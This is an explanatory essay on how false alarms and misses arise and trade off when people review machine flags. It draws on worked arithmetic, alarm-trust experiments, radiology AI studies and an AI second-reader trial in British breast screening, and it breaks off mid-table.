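# False positives and false negatives when people and machines decide together

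## The two errors and the choice between them

In many public services, people now use a machine's output when making decisions. A radiologist reads a mammogram that software has already scored for signs of cancer. A call screener at a child protection hotline considers a report alongside a risk score, and a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial gets an estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Benefit agencies use software to flag possible fraud in claims, and chatbot companies use it to flag possible threats in conversations. Usually the machine flags, scores or recommends, and a person, the reviewer, checks its output before a decision takes effect.

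Such a decision can go wrong in two ways. A positive is a judgment that the thing looked for (cancer, danger, fraud, a threat) is present, and a negative is a judgment that it is absent. A false positive, or false alarm, is a case that someone flags or acts on although the thing is absent. A false negative, or miss, is a case that everyone passes over although the thing is present. The two errors usually hurt different people in different ways, so it matters which of them a service tries to avoid.

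"Positive" does not imply approval here, and writers define it differently. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, in an article on how people and machines should settle disagreements, calls a loan to someone likely to default a false positive, because it treats approval as the positive outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls the same loan a false negative, because the lender is looking for defaulters and missed this one. Both usages are coherent, but anyone who applies one source's figures under the other's definition will swap the two errors. If "positive" means that the thing looked for is present, the bad loan is a miss, or false negative, and the refusal of a sound borrower is a false alarm, or false positive.

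### Ten thousand cases

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 cases are real. That share, 1 per cent, is the base rate. The machine flags 90 per cent of the real cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Real cases | Nothing to find | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, which gives a positive predictive value of about 15 per cent. This surprises people, since the machine wrongly flags only one in twenty of the cases with nothing to find. But there are 9,900 of those cases, so they produce 495 false alarms, far more than the 90 correct flags from the 100 real cases. With 1,000 real cases among the 10,000, the same machine would give 900 correct flags and 450 false alarms, and two flags in three would be right. So to judge how far to trust a flag, a reviewer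 needs the base rate in the place where the machine will run as well as the vendor's figures for sensitivity and specificity.

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative, is 99.9 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 99 per cent of all cases are negative to begin with. The 10 misses are among 9,415 unflagged cases, about one in 940, and nothing obvious distinguishes them. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this machine gets about 95 per cent of cases right, while one that never flagged anything would get 99 per cent right and miss every real case.

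### A reviewer who sees only the flags

If a skilled reviewer checks only the 585 flags, she might reject 80 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly reject 20 per cent of the real cases. False alarms would fall from 495 to 99. She would pass 72 of the 90 real cases and reject 18, so misses would rise from 10 to 28. The proportion of real cases would rise from 15 per cent of the original flags to 42 per cent of those she passed, and anyone who looked only at the cases she passed would see a large improvement.

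The reviewer cannot bring the misses below 10, because she never sees the cases the machine missed. A perfect reviewer would clear all 495 false alarms and confirm all 90 real cases, but those 10 would still be missed. In general, the sensitivity of the pair is the machine's sensitivity multiplied by the share of correct flags that the reviewer upholds (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). Since that share is at most one, the pair's sensitivity cannot be higher than the machine's.

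Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, used two COVID-19 tests to show how the balance between the two errors depends on which results are retested. They assumed a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent for a rapid antigen test, and 90 and 98 per cent for a laboratory PCR test. In a simulated population of 100,000 with 20,000 infections, the rapid test alone found 14,000 infected people and raised 2,400 false alarms. Retesting only the positives with PCR cut the false alarms to 48 but reduced the infections found to 12,600. Retesting only the negatives increased the infections found to 19,400 and the false alarms to 3,952.

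The choice of pile also sets the workload. If the reviewer in the example went through the unflagged cases instead, with the same rates of error, she would recover 8 of the 10 misses and add 1,881 false alarms:

| | False alarms | Misses | Cases reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine alone | 495 | 10 | 0 |
| Reviewer checks the flags | 99 | 28 | 585 |
| Reviewer checks the rest | 2,376 | 2 | 9,415 |

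Most services understandably have their reviewers check the flagged cases. The alternative would take sixteen times as much work, nearly all of it on cases where there is nothing to find.

The last row is probably too optimistic as well. It assumes that the reviewer does as well on the cases the machine missed as on the ones it caught. As Pokharel and colleagues explain, if two tests tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, the second does better on the first test's positives and worse on its negatives. A reviewer who relies on the same signs as the machine will uphold its correct flags but overlook the cases it missed. A second look at the unflagged cases is worthwhile when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks.

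Under another arrangement, the person and the machine have an equal vote, and a flag from either is enough to act. Debevoise & Plimpton recommend it for a photographed mole, where a false alarm leads to a small biopsy. Adding the machine this way can increase the total number of errors and still improve the outcome, because the extra errors are false alarms, which do less harm than missed cancers.

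### The cost rule

"Cheap" can be made exact. Let p be the probability that a case is real. Acting on it risks a false alarm, which costs C_FP and happens with probability 1 − p. Leaving it alone risks a miss, which costs C_FN and happens with probability p. Acting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and rearranging gives the rule: act when p is greater than C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

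That fraction is the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5, and it makes sense to act when the case is more likely real than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose ten cases each have a probability of 0.1, and count the harm of a false alarm as 1. Acting on all ten brings nine false alarms on average, for a total harm of 9. Ignoring them all brings one miss on average, which also has a harm of 9, so the two policies are equally bad, as they should be at the threshold. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can therefore be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false, a conclusion people tend to resist. For example, a bank may sensibly delay a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

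The harm from each error has to be measured against the result of the correct decision for that case. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or are severely harmed: 95 for an undetected cancer, 15 for a detected cancer, since some of those patients fare badly anyway, and 5 for an unnecessary operation. The added harm from a miss is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the risk threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6 per cent. If treatment hardly worked and detected cancers scored 90, a miss would add only 5, and the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. The harm from a miss depends on how much the right decision would have helped, as well as on how bad the outcome was.

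The rule also gives a way to judge the reviewer. She removed 396 false alarms and created 18 misses, or 22 false alarms removed for each miss created. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, she is well worth having, leaving her time aside, because the total harm, measured in false alarms, falls from 495 + (9 × 10) = 585 to 99 + (9 × 28) = 351. If a miss is worse than 22 false alarms, she does net harm. Her accuracy is the same in both cases, so whether she improves the system depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

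Reviewing a case has its own drawbacks, which the rule can also take into account. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can treat, withhold treatment or order another test first. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only between the two. A human check on a machine's flag plays the same role as that test.

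In practice, the rule works only with real probabilities and a cost for each kind of error. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, notes that scores which merely rank cases are not enough. The model has to be calibrated, so that of the cases it puts at 30 per cent, about 30 in 100 turn out to be real. People dispute the costs, and Wynants and colleagues concede that reliable figures are rarely available. They suggest asking how many false alarms one would tolerate to find one real case. Tolerating sixteen unnecessary operations per cancer found gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 16), or about 6 per cent, as before. Hospitals can set the threshold even less formally. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes showing clinicians the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value at several thresholds and letting them choose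 one they find acceptable. This takes staff time into account but leaves the value placed on a miss implicit.

### Moving the threshold and telling cases apart

Most machines of this kind produce a score, and the threshold is a line that someone draws across it. Lowering the line catches more real cases and raises more false alarms. Raising it does the opposite. Wynants and colleagues report what happened to ADNEX, in a dataset where 41 per cent of the tumours were malignant:

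| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 31% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Per 100 patients, that is roughly 1 miss and 23 false alarms at the top of the table, and 10 misses and 6 false alarms at the bottom. It is one model throughout. Wynants and colleagues insist for this reason that a risk model has no such thing as "the" sensitivity, and a sensitivity quoted without its threshold means very little. (The 31 per cent line produced the fewest errors in total. For a perfectly calibrated model that line would sit at 50 per cent, so the probabilities probably ran a little low in these patients, or the sample was a bit unlucky.)

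Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a machine or a person separates real cases from the rest, wherever the threshold is set. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen case with nothing to find. Better discrimination can reduce both errors at once, which moving a machine's threshold cannot do. In the 10,000 cases, a machine with 95 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity would produce 5 misses and 297 false alarms, compared with the original machine's 10 and 495.

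The trade-off between the original machine's misses and false alarms depends on how its scores are spread. The textbook assumption is two bell curves of equal width, one for the real cases and one for the rest. Under that assumption, the figures already given determine how many misses would accompany any number of false alarms. Halving the misses to 5 would double the false alarms to about 990. A stricter threshold that cut the false alarms to 99 would leave about 27 misses.

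With the reviewer, there were 99 false alarms and 28 misses. On the bell-curve assumption, a stricter threshold would have achieved the same result without anyone reviewing the 585 cases. Real scores seldom fit that assumption so neatly, and a reviewer who has information the machine lacks should do better than the stricter threshold. Still, the right comparison is between the reviewer and machine together and the machine alone at the stricter threshold. The more natural comparison, with the machine at its old threshold, credits the reviewer with an improvement that may come only from moving the threshold.

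Under the same assumption, a threshold of 0.1 would give about 111 false alarms and 26 misses. This threshold is stricter than the machine's original line, even though 15 per cent of the original flags were right, because the cost rule applies to each case separately and 15 per cent is an average over strong and weak flags. Cases just over the original line were real less than 2 per cent of the time.

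### Errors that nobody sees

All of this arithmetic assumes that someone knows which cases were real. In practice the decision often settles whether anyone will find out.

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which earlier human choices determine which outcomes are on record. D'Amour ran into it as a graduate student advising a microlending company. He could check the model where it would have refused a loan that the officers had made, because there was a repayment record. He could not check it where the model would have lent and the officers had refused. In both settings, detaining the defendant or refusing the loan prevents the outcome that would reveal a false alarm, while misses become visible when a released defendant absconds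 or a borrower defaults.

In other settings, only acting reveals the truth, so the misses stay hidden. A biopsy shows whether a lump was cancer, and without one the patient may not know for years. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that medical researchers have long used the term verification bias for the resulting distortion, in which a test looks better or worse than it is because only selected patients go on to the definitive examination. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for the reports that staff chose to investigate.

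Suppose an agency investigates the 171 cases that remain after review and learns the truth about only those. Its records will show 72 real cases and 99 false alarms, so it can calculate that 42 per cent of its investigations were justified. But it can't calculate its sensitivity, because its records don't include the 28 real cases it missed. If the reviewer became stricter, the percentage of justified investigations would probably rise, and the agency's figures would look better even though it was missing more real cases.

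Statistical methods narrow the gap but don't close it. D'Amour explains a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues that puts upper and lower limits on how a machine acting alone would compare with the people now deciding. When there is only one group of human decisions to learn from, the limits move further apart as the share of cases that the people refused and the machine would have accepted grows, because any of those cases could have turned out well or badly. A single figure requires further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among cases with the same recorded facts, those with known outcomes resemble those without. This assumption is hard to believe when a judge has seen the defendant and heard things that were never recorded in the file.

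Nobody has to answer for an error that nobody records. In *There's no single error rate*, MacIver gives the example of a car factory. If an unsafe car passes inspection, it breaks down on the road and somebody finds out, but if a safe car fails, it may be scrapped and no one ever learns that it was fine. His rule of thumb is that when the visible error rate is low, the hidden one is probably high. This assumes a fixed level of skill, since a better inspector could keep both rates low. Still, an inspector whose boss sees only breakdowns will be tempted to fail more cars.

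The economist Canice Prendergast has studied this in public agencies, where much oversight starts with a complaint. Chicago Booth's *From 2005* (2005) sets out his reasoning. A guilty suspect whom the police let go does not complain, and neither does an applicant who gets a benefit in error. The official therefore hears about only one of the two errors, and can avoid trouble by giving people what they want.

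Los Angeles provided something close to a test. From 1998, after a corruption scandal, the city's police department automatically investigated every complaint against an officer. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 the next year, according to a summary of *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The study found that arrests relative to crimes fell by 40 per cent by 2002. Officers described what they were doing as driving past and waving. In late 2002 commanders gained the power to dismiss complaints they thought frivolous, a change that nobody publicised, and by 2006 the arrest rate had returned to its original level. The county sheriff's department, which polices neighbouring areas, including some surrounded by the city, showed no such swing.

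The fit is imperfect, since people complained about rough treatment as well as wrongful arrest. The fall also does not show that the earlier level was right. Prendergast allows that some of the lost arrests may have depended on excessive force, in which case the city was better off without them. He argues that the reform gave more power to suspects, who suffer from one error, and did almost nothing for the victims of crime, who suffer from the other. He does not oppose the closer scrutiny, but he wants victims to have a comparable way to trigger an investigation when the police fail to act.

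## Experiments with alarms, and the case for watching for both errors

A reviewer who checks only the machine's flags cannot catch anything the machine missed. Designers often hope that the expert working beside the machine will doubt a flag when there is reason to and keep searching when there is no flag.

In theory, there is a good case for watching for both errors. The machine makes both, and an expert who is alert to both can correct some of each. Her corrections can also help developers improve the machine. If she reports only false alarms, their easiest response is to raise the alarm threshold, which causes more misses that she won't report. To make the machine better at telling cases apart, they need examples of both errors.

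The objection to watching for both errors is that attention is limited. In the example of 10,000 cases, going through the unflagged ones took sixteen times as much work as checking the flags. An expert who only skims them will probably find few of the misses, and she will have less time to check the flags. Psychologists who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms have run experiments on what people actually do, mostly with students and student pilots.

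### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, proposed in the early 2000s that trust in an alarm system takes two forms. Compliance is taking the recommended action when the system gives a warning, and reliance is taking no action when it gives none. A driver who brakes at a collision warning is complying, and one who looks down at the radio because no warning has sounded is relying.

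Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that, in theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative predictive value. This follows from the cost rule. When the machine flags a case, the probability that the case is real is the positive predictive value, regardless of how often the machine is right when it stays silent. When there is no flag, the probability is one minus the negative predictive value.

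If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should act on any case with more than a 10 per cent chance of being real. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 15 per cent of the cases the machine flags are real, compared with only about 0.1 per cent of those it doesn't flag. A reviewer who knows only whether a case was flagged should therefore act on the flagged cases and leave the others alone. If the machine starts to raise three times as many false alarms but misses no more cases, only about 6 per cent of its flags are right, so she should stop acting on a flag alone. Unflagged cases are still real only about 0.1 per cent of the time, so she has no new reason to search them.

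If false alarms and misses had separate effects on users, designers could steer users' behaviour by adjusting how often a machine made each error. Many false alarms would make users sceptical of its flags without changing how they responded when it was silent. Many misses would make them search when it was silent without changing how they responded to its flags.

### False alarms and the trust in silence

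In an early test, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone between waypoints, look for targets on the ground and watch four gauges, with a sound to alert them when a gauge showed a failure. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports that extra misses in this test affected only the measures of reliance, as the theory predicts, but extra false alarms seemed to lower both reliance and compliance. The measures were too coarse to settle whether false alarms affect both.

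In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of this with an eye tracker and 39 student pilots in four groups. Each pilot faced ten system failures. One unreliable alert raised three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other raised one false alarm and missed three failures.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
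| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking time on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Looking time on the ground search | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The pilots whose alert was prone to misses behaved as a designer would ideally want. They didn't trust the alert's silence, and they watched the gauges even more than pilots who had no alert. This left them less attention for the ground, and when they were busy they still detected fewer failures than the pilots without an alert. The pilots who heard more false alarms were slow to look, and then spent roughly another seven seconds checking the gauges before they responded. They also watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with a perfect alert, although their own alert missed only one failure. Each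 group had about ten pilots, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley wanted firmer evidence, so they designed an experiment with many more errors, published in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that was always right. The third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid missed 32 of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms. The experimenters told the students which error to expect.

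Students with the miss-prone aid behaved as the theory predicts. They answered a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), but their joystick work suffered because they kept checking the gauge. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to answer a true alarm, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no aid took to spot the failure themselves. Their joystick work also suffered, even while the aid was silent, when they had no reason to check the gauge because the aid never missed a failure. So false alarms damaged both responses, while misses appeared to affect only reliance.

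The design leaves some doubt about this. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and was right in 40 of them, so an alarm raised the probability of a failure only from 50 to 56 per cent. Students who knew that an alarm would almost certainly come, and that they would have to check it, had good reason to look at the gauge beforehand. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but point out that any early look did not make the students quicker once the alarm sounded.

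Wiczorek and colleagues ran a test with less extreme aids. Sixty students searched blurred grids of nine digits for a 3. Before each grid they saw either a red cue, meaning the 3 was there, or a green cue, meaning it was not. For some students, the red cue was right 90 per cent of the time and the green cue was right either 75 or 95 per cent of the time. The green cue's accuracy made no detectable difference to how much these students followed the red cue. For the others, the green cue was right 90 per cent of the time and the red cue's accuracy varied. When the red cue was right only 75 per cent of the time, the students stopped using the green cue altogether.

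Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that this lopsided result arises because people are more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm. Any doubt about the machine, whatever its source, then makes them unwilling to trust it when it raises no alarm. Another explanation is that people notice false alarms more, since an alarm that sounds for no reason is obvious and annoying, while a miss may pass without anyone knowing. That explanation fits this experiment less well, because a cue appeared before every grid and the students learned after each answer whether they had been right, so the two errors were about equally visible.

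Fear of a miss should depend on what the miss would mean, and Wiczorek and Meyer varied that meaning in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*. Seventy-two students did a similar search and could give up 2 points for a second look. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Some students read that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, while others read that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

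With a machine prone to false alarms, students in the cancer version bought more second looks than anyone else, and they checked both the "target" and the "no target" cues. Those with the same machine in the tissue version bought the fewest. A machine prone to misses led people to check mainly the "no target" cues in both versions. Even when the machine was equally accurate in both directions, people checked "no target" more often, which fits the idea that they fear misses. Wiczorek and Meyer urge caution, partly because the version made no difference with two of the three machines, contrary to their prediction. Still, the points were the same in both versions, and with the machine prone to false alarms, changing the description of the job was enough to affect how much people checked. The way a manager describes the job's purpose might have a similar effect.

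### The cry wolf effect

False alarms reduce compliance, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. After enough false alarms, people respond late or stop responding, and they miss real events that the alarm correctly detected. Wiczorek and Meyer explain that designers make this more likely because they usually follow a fail-safe approach and set the threshold low, accepting more false alarms to avoid misses.

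Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found something similar using dashcam videos. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched short clips, each containing a hazard, and said which side it was on. When warnings were in use, beeps accompanied 80 per cent of the clips. The drivers located hazards faster with the warnings, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared. In the second experiment, with 48 other drivers, half the clips contained no hazard and some of the beeps were false alarms. The warnings did not help these drivers, whether 80 per cent or 50 per cent of them were correct.

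The false alarms may not be the whole reason. Drivers in the first experiment knew that every clip contained a hazard, so a beep could only signal when to look. Drivers in the second were so accurate without help that warnings could do little to improve their performance. Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies with contrary results. In some, drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, despite a false alarm rate above 20 per cent. In others, compliance changed little as the false alarm rate varied, and one study reported a benefit from having some false alarms, compared with perfect alarms.

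*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, by Wickens and Colcombe, reports a clearer benefit. Student pilots kept a cursor steady, to simulate flying, while they watched a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. For 12 pilots, the basic alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in every 80 aircraft. For another 12, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The pilots who heard more false alarms were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes. They scored 3.38 on d′, which measures the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations, while the other pilots scored 1.89. Their steering error was also about a tenth lower. They responded about a second later under some conditions, so the cry wolf effect was present but small.

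Wickens and Colcombe can't fully explain such a large improvement. They compared two separate experiments, and the alert with more false alarms was also slightly better at detecting conflicts. They warn against applying the result where real events are very rare. About 70 per cent of the alerts in the second experiment were right, compared with 15 per cent of those in the 10,000 cases.

How people respond to an alarm also depends on whether they can check it easily. Wiczorek and Meyer report from earlier research that people who can look at the underlying data tend to check doubtful alarms instead of ignoring them. The false alarms then take up their time, but they still respond to the real event.

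### Following the machine into its errors

People can also err by trusting the machine too much. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 adults to find naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. A detection system drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. It was right in 83 per cent of images throughout, but the balance of its errors changed. In one block of 100 images it raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, and in another it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5.

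The experimenters told one group about the change but not the other. When the system raised more false alarms, the uninformed group became more willing to report a mine, although mines were no more common. This is the reverse of the cry wolf effect. Knocton and colleagues attribute it to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. Automation bias can lead a person to accept a false flag or to assume that nothing is there when the machine flags nothing, and some laws now require organisations to guard against it. The participants got no feedback while they worked with the system, so they had little chance to learn which of its boxes were wrong.

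The informed group trusted the system more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same in both blocks, but they were no better at finding mines. Neither version of the system improved on unaided work. After some practice, people got 84 per cent of images right alone and 81 or 82 per cent with the system.

The experimenters may have given operators the wrong number. The script they used put false alarms at 24 per cent of trials, but the true figure was 24 per cent of the images without a mine, or 12 per cent of all images. And according to Meyer's theory, people judging a flag need to know what share of flags are right. That share was 87 per cent in one block and 79 per cent in the other, a smaller change than a doubling of false alarms suggests. Knocton and colleagues propose giving operators this figure in future studies.

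### Doctors and recent AI

A student who has just learned to read sonar images has little knowledge to check a machine's advice against. Doctors have much more, and two recent studies recorded how they responded to an AI's errors.

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 American physicians read 750 still images, 250 of which showed an abnormality. They read each image once alone and once with an AI that marked each finding it covered as suspected or not suspected. At least one author is affiliated with Sonio, which makes the AI. With the AI, the physicians' sensitivity rose from 54 to 89 per cent, their specificity rose from 81 to 88 per cent, and their average time per image fell from 40 to 23 seconds.

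The AI was wrong in 12 per cent of cases. The physicians followed it in 70 per cent of its misses and 76 per cent of its false positives. The paper classes 26 per cent of the AI's errors as misses and 64 per cent as false positives, which leaves a tenth unexplained. It also gives three different figures for the share of false positives that the physicians rejected (30, 24 and 23 per cent), and only 24 is consistent with the 76 per cent they followed. On any of these figures, the physicians accepted most of the AI's errors of both kinds.

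The AI did not necessarily cause these errors. Working alone, the physicians missed 46 per cent of abnormalities, so they would probably have missed many of the same ones without it. The false positives look more like automation bias. The physicians raised false alarms at a rate of about 19 per cent when working alone, yet they accepted 76 per cent of the AI's false alarms. Part of that gap must come from the images, since one that misleads a machine is often hard for a person too. Comparing each physician's answers on those images with and without the AI would separate the two causes.

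In the other study the doctors were better than the machine. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial AI on 336 X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare condition that makes bones break easily. The developers had not trained the AI specifically for this condition. Seven radiologists marked fractures first on their own and then, at least eight weeks later, with the AI's output in view. At least five of the seven disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and raised a false alarm in the other 24.

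It would be easy to read these as 76 successful overrides, but the radiologists had not yet seen the AI's output. Pauling and colleagues compared their unaided readings with the AI working alone. The figure shows that the radiologists knew enough to correct both kinds of error. How they used that knowledge once the AI's output was in front of them is a separate question, and the answer depends on what one counts. The figures for radiologists are averages per person:

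| | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms, counted by image | 31 | 32 | 14 |
| Misses, counted by image | 29 | 20 | 15 |
| False alarms, counted by fracture | 62 | 59 | 36 |
| Misses, counted by fracture | 80 | 41 | 47 |

The count by image treats a radiologist as right if she marks anything on an X-ray that contains a fracture, and by that measure false alarms and misses both fell. By the stricter count of individual fractures, false alarms fell but misses rose. Where the AI had marked nothing, the average radiologist withdrew about 35 marks, 19 on false alarms and 16 on real fractures. She also added about 13 real fractures that the AI had found. Radiologists working alone tended to mark too much, and seeing no mark from the AI made them more cautious.

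However, the radiologists did not simply defer to the AI. The AI missed 80 of the 206 fractures, and the radiologists, who could see its output, missed 47 on average. Even if the AI also missed all 47 of those, the average radiologist found at least 33 fractures that the AI had missed. Some of the changes between the two readings had nothing to do with the AI. Of the 72 changes the average radiologist made, 22 went against the AI, and no control group read the X-rays twice without it.

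### When people can watch for both errors

People can catch a machine's misses if they have time to look. In the joystick experiment, students who expected misses accepted only 5 per cent of them, while students who expected false alarms accepted 35 per cent of them. In the drone study with the eye tracker, pilots who were not busy detected every failure, whichever alert they had. Their performance suffered under heavy workload. This supports the objection about attention, but it also suggests that workload matters more than any basic inability to keep both errors in mind.

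Time helps little without some independent knowledge. The students who searched for a 3 were less accurate with the cue than they would have been if they had always followed it. Where the cue was right about 90 per cent of the time or more in both directions, following it would have given a d′ of 3.03, but the students managed 2.05 in their first block with the cue and 2.39 in their second. They overruled a machine that was better at the task than they were. The radiologists, by contrast, could recover so many missed fractures because they knew things about children's bones that the AI had not learned.

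Feedback only partly helps people judge when to defer to a machine. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones with an aid that was either better or worse at the task than people. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right led them to make better use of the good aid, but did not stop them from following the bad one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the work as a team effort in which nobody has settled who is responsible for what. If so, a service might do better to tell its reviewers which of the machine's outputs to question than to ask for general vigilance.

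The largest gap in this evidence concerns rare events. In most of the laboratory experiments, half the trials contained something to find. A third of the ultrasound images were abnormal, and 44 per cent of the X-rays showed a fracture. Nobody in these studies searched for anything as rare as the misses among the 10,000 cases, although readers of screening mammograms come much closer. Someone who searches for such misses will rarely find one. It is more realistic to ask an expert to doubt the flags and to search a small part of the unflagged cases, such as those just below the threshold or those where she has information that the machine lacks.

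## Breast screening with AI readers

Fewer than 1 per cent of screening mammograms (X-rays of the breasts of women without symptoms) show a cancer, so cancers are about as rare as the real cases in the example of 10,000. Rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory search in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Trained readers have the same difficulty. When researchers slipped mammograms with known cancers into a clinic's normal work, the readers missed 30 per cent of them.

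Many European programmes use double reading, which mainly reduces misses. Two specialists judge each mammogram, and either can propose a recall, which means asking the woman back for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further reading that settles whether to recall her. Arbitration mainly reduces false alarms, and some British centres also use it when both readers want a recall.

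Using two readers requires many specialists. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put the United Kingdom's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30 per cent, and it is forecast to reach 40 per cent by 2028. An AI that could replace one of the two readers would save a great deal of work, as long as it did not upset the balance between false positives and false negatives.

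### What each error costs

A false alarm in screening is the recall of a woman who has no cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed women at 12 German sites. Of every 1,000 women screened, about 42 came back for more tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. So about 36 had a false alarm, and roughly 4 of them had a biopsy that found no cancer. False alarms cause anxiety and use scans and appointments that the programme could have given to someone who was ill.

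Misses are harder to count, because the woman goes home with a normal result. If doctors diagnose a cancer before her next screening appointment, usually because she has noticed symptoms, it is called an interval cancer. If she has no symptoms, the cancer may turn up at the next round, which in Britain is three years later. Some of these tumours were absent or invisible on the earlier scan, so not all of them are reading errors. Interval cancers are still the best measure a programme has of what it misses, but it takes years to count them. A delayed diagnosis can also give a cancer time to grow and spread, which screening is meant to prevent.

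### The British arbitration study

Warren and colleagues studied the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, most of them from 2016, and records of what happened to each woman over the next 39 months. They excluded about 9 per cent, mainly because the AI could not process scans with implants or an unusual number of images, which left 45,602 women. The human arm kept the opinions of the two original readers, while the AI arm replaced the second reader with a system made by Google, which also employs several of the researchers. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it, following each centre's normal rules.

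The AI did well on the study's main measure. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2 per cent in the AI arm and 48.0 per cent in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8 and 96.5 per cent respectively. The sensitivities look low because they count every cancer found within 39 months, including those no reader noticed at the time. The number of first and second readings fell by 46 per cent, counting the scans that the AI could not process, while arbitrations rose by 53 per cent. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by about 40 per cent.

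The figures from before arbitration are more surprising. At that stage, Warren and colleagues counted a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her:

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
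| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

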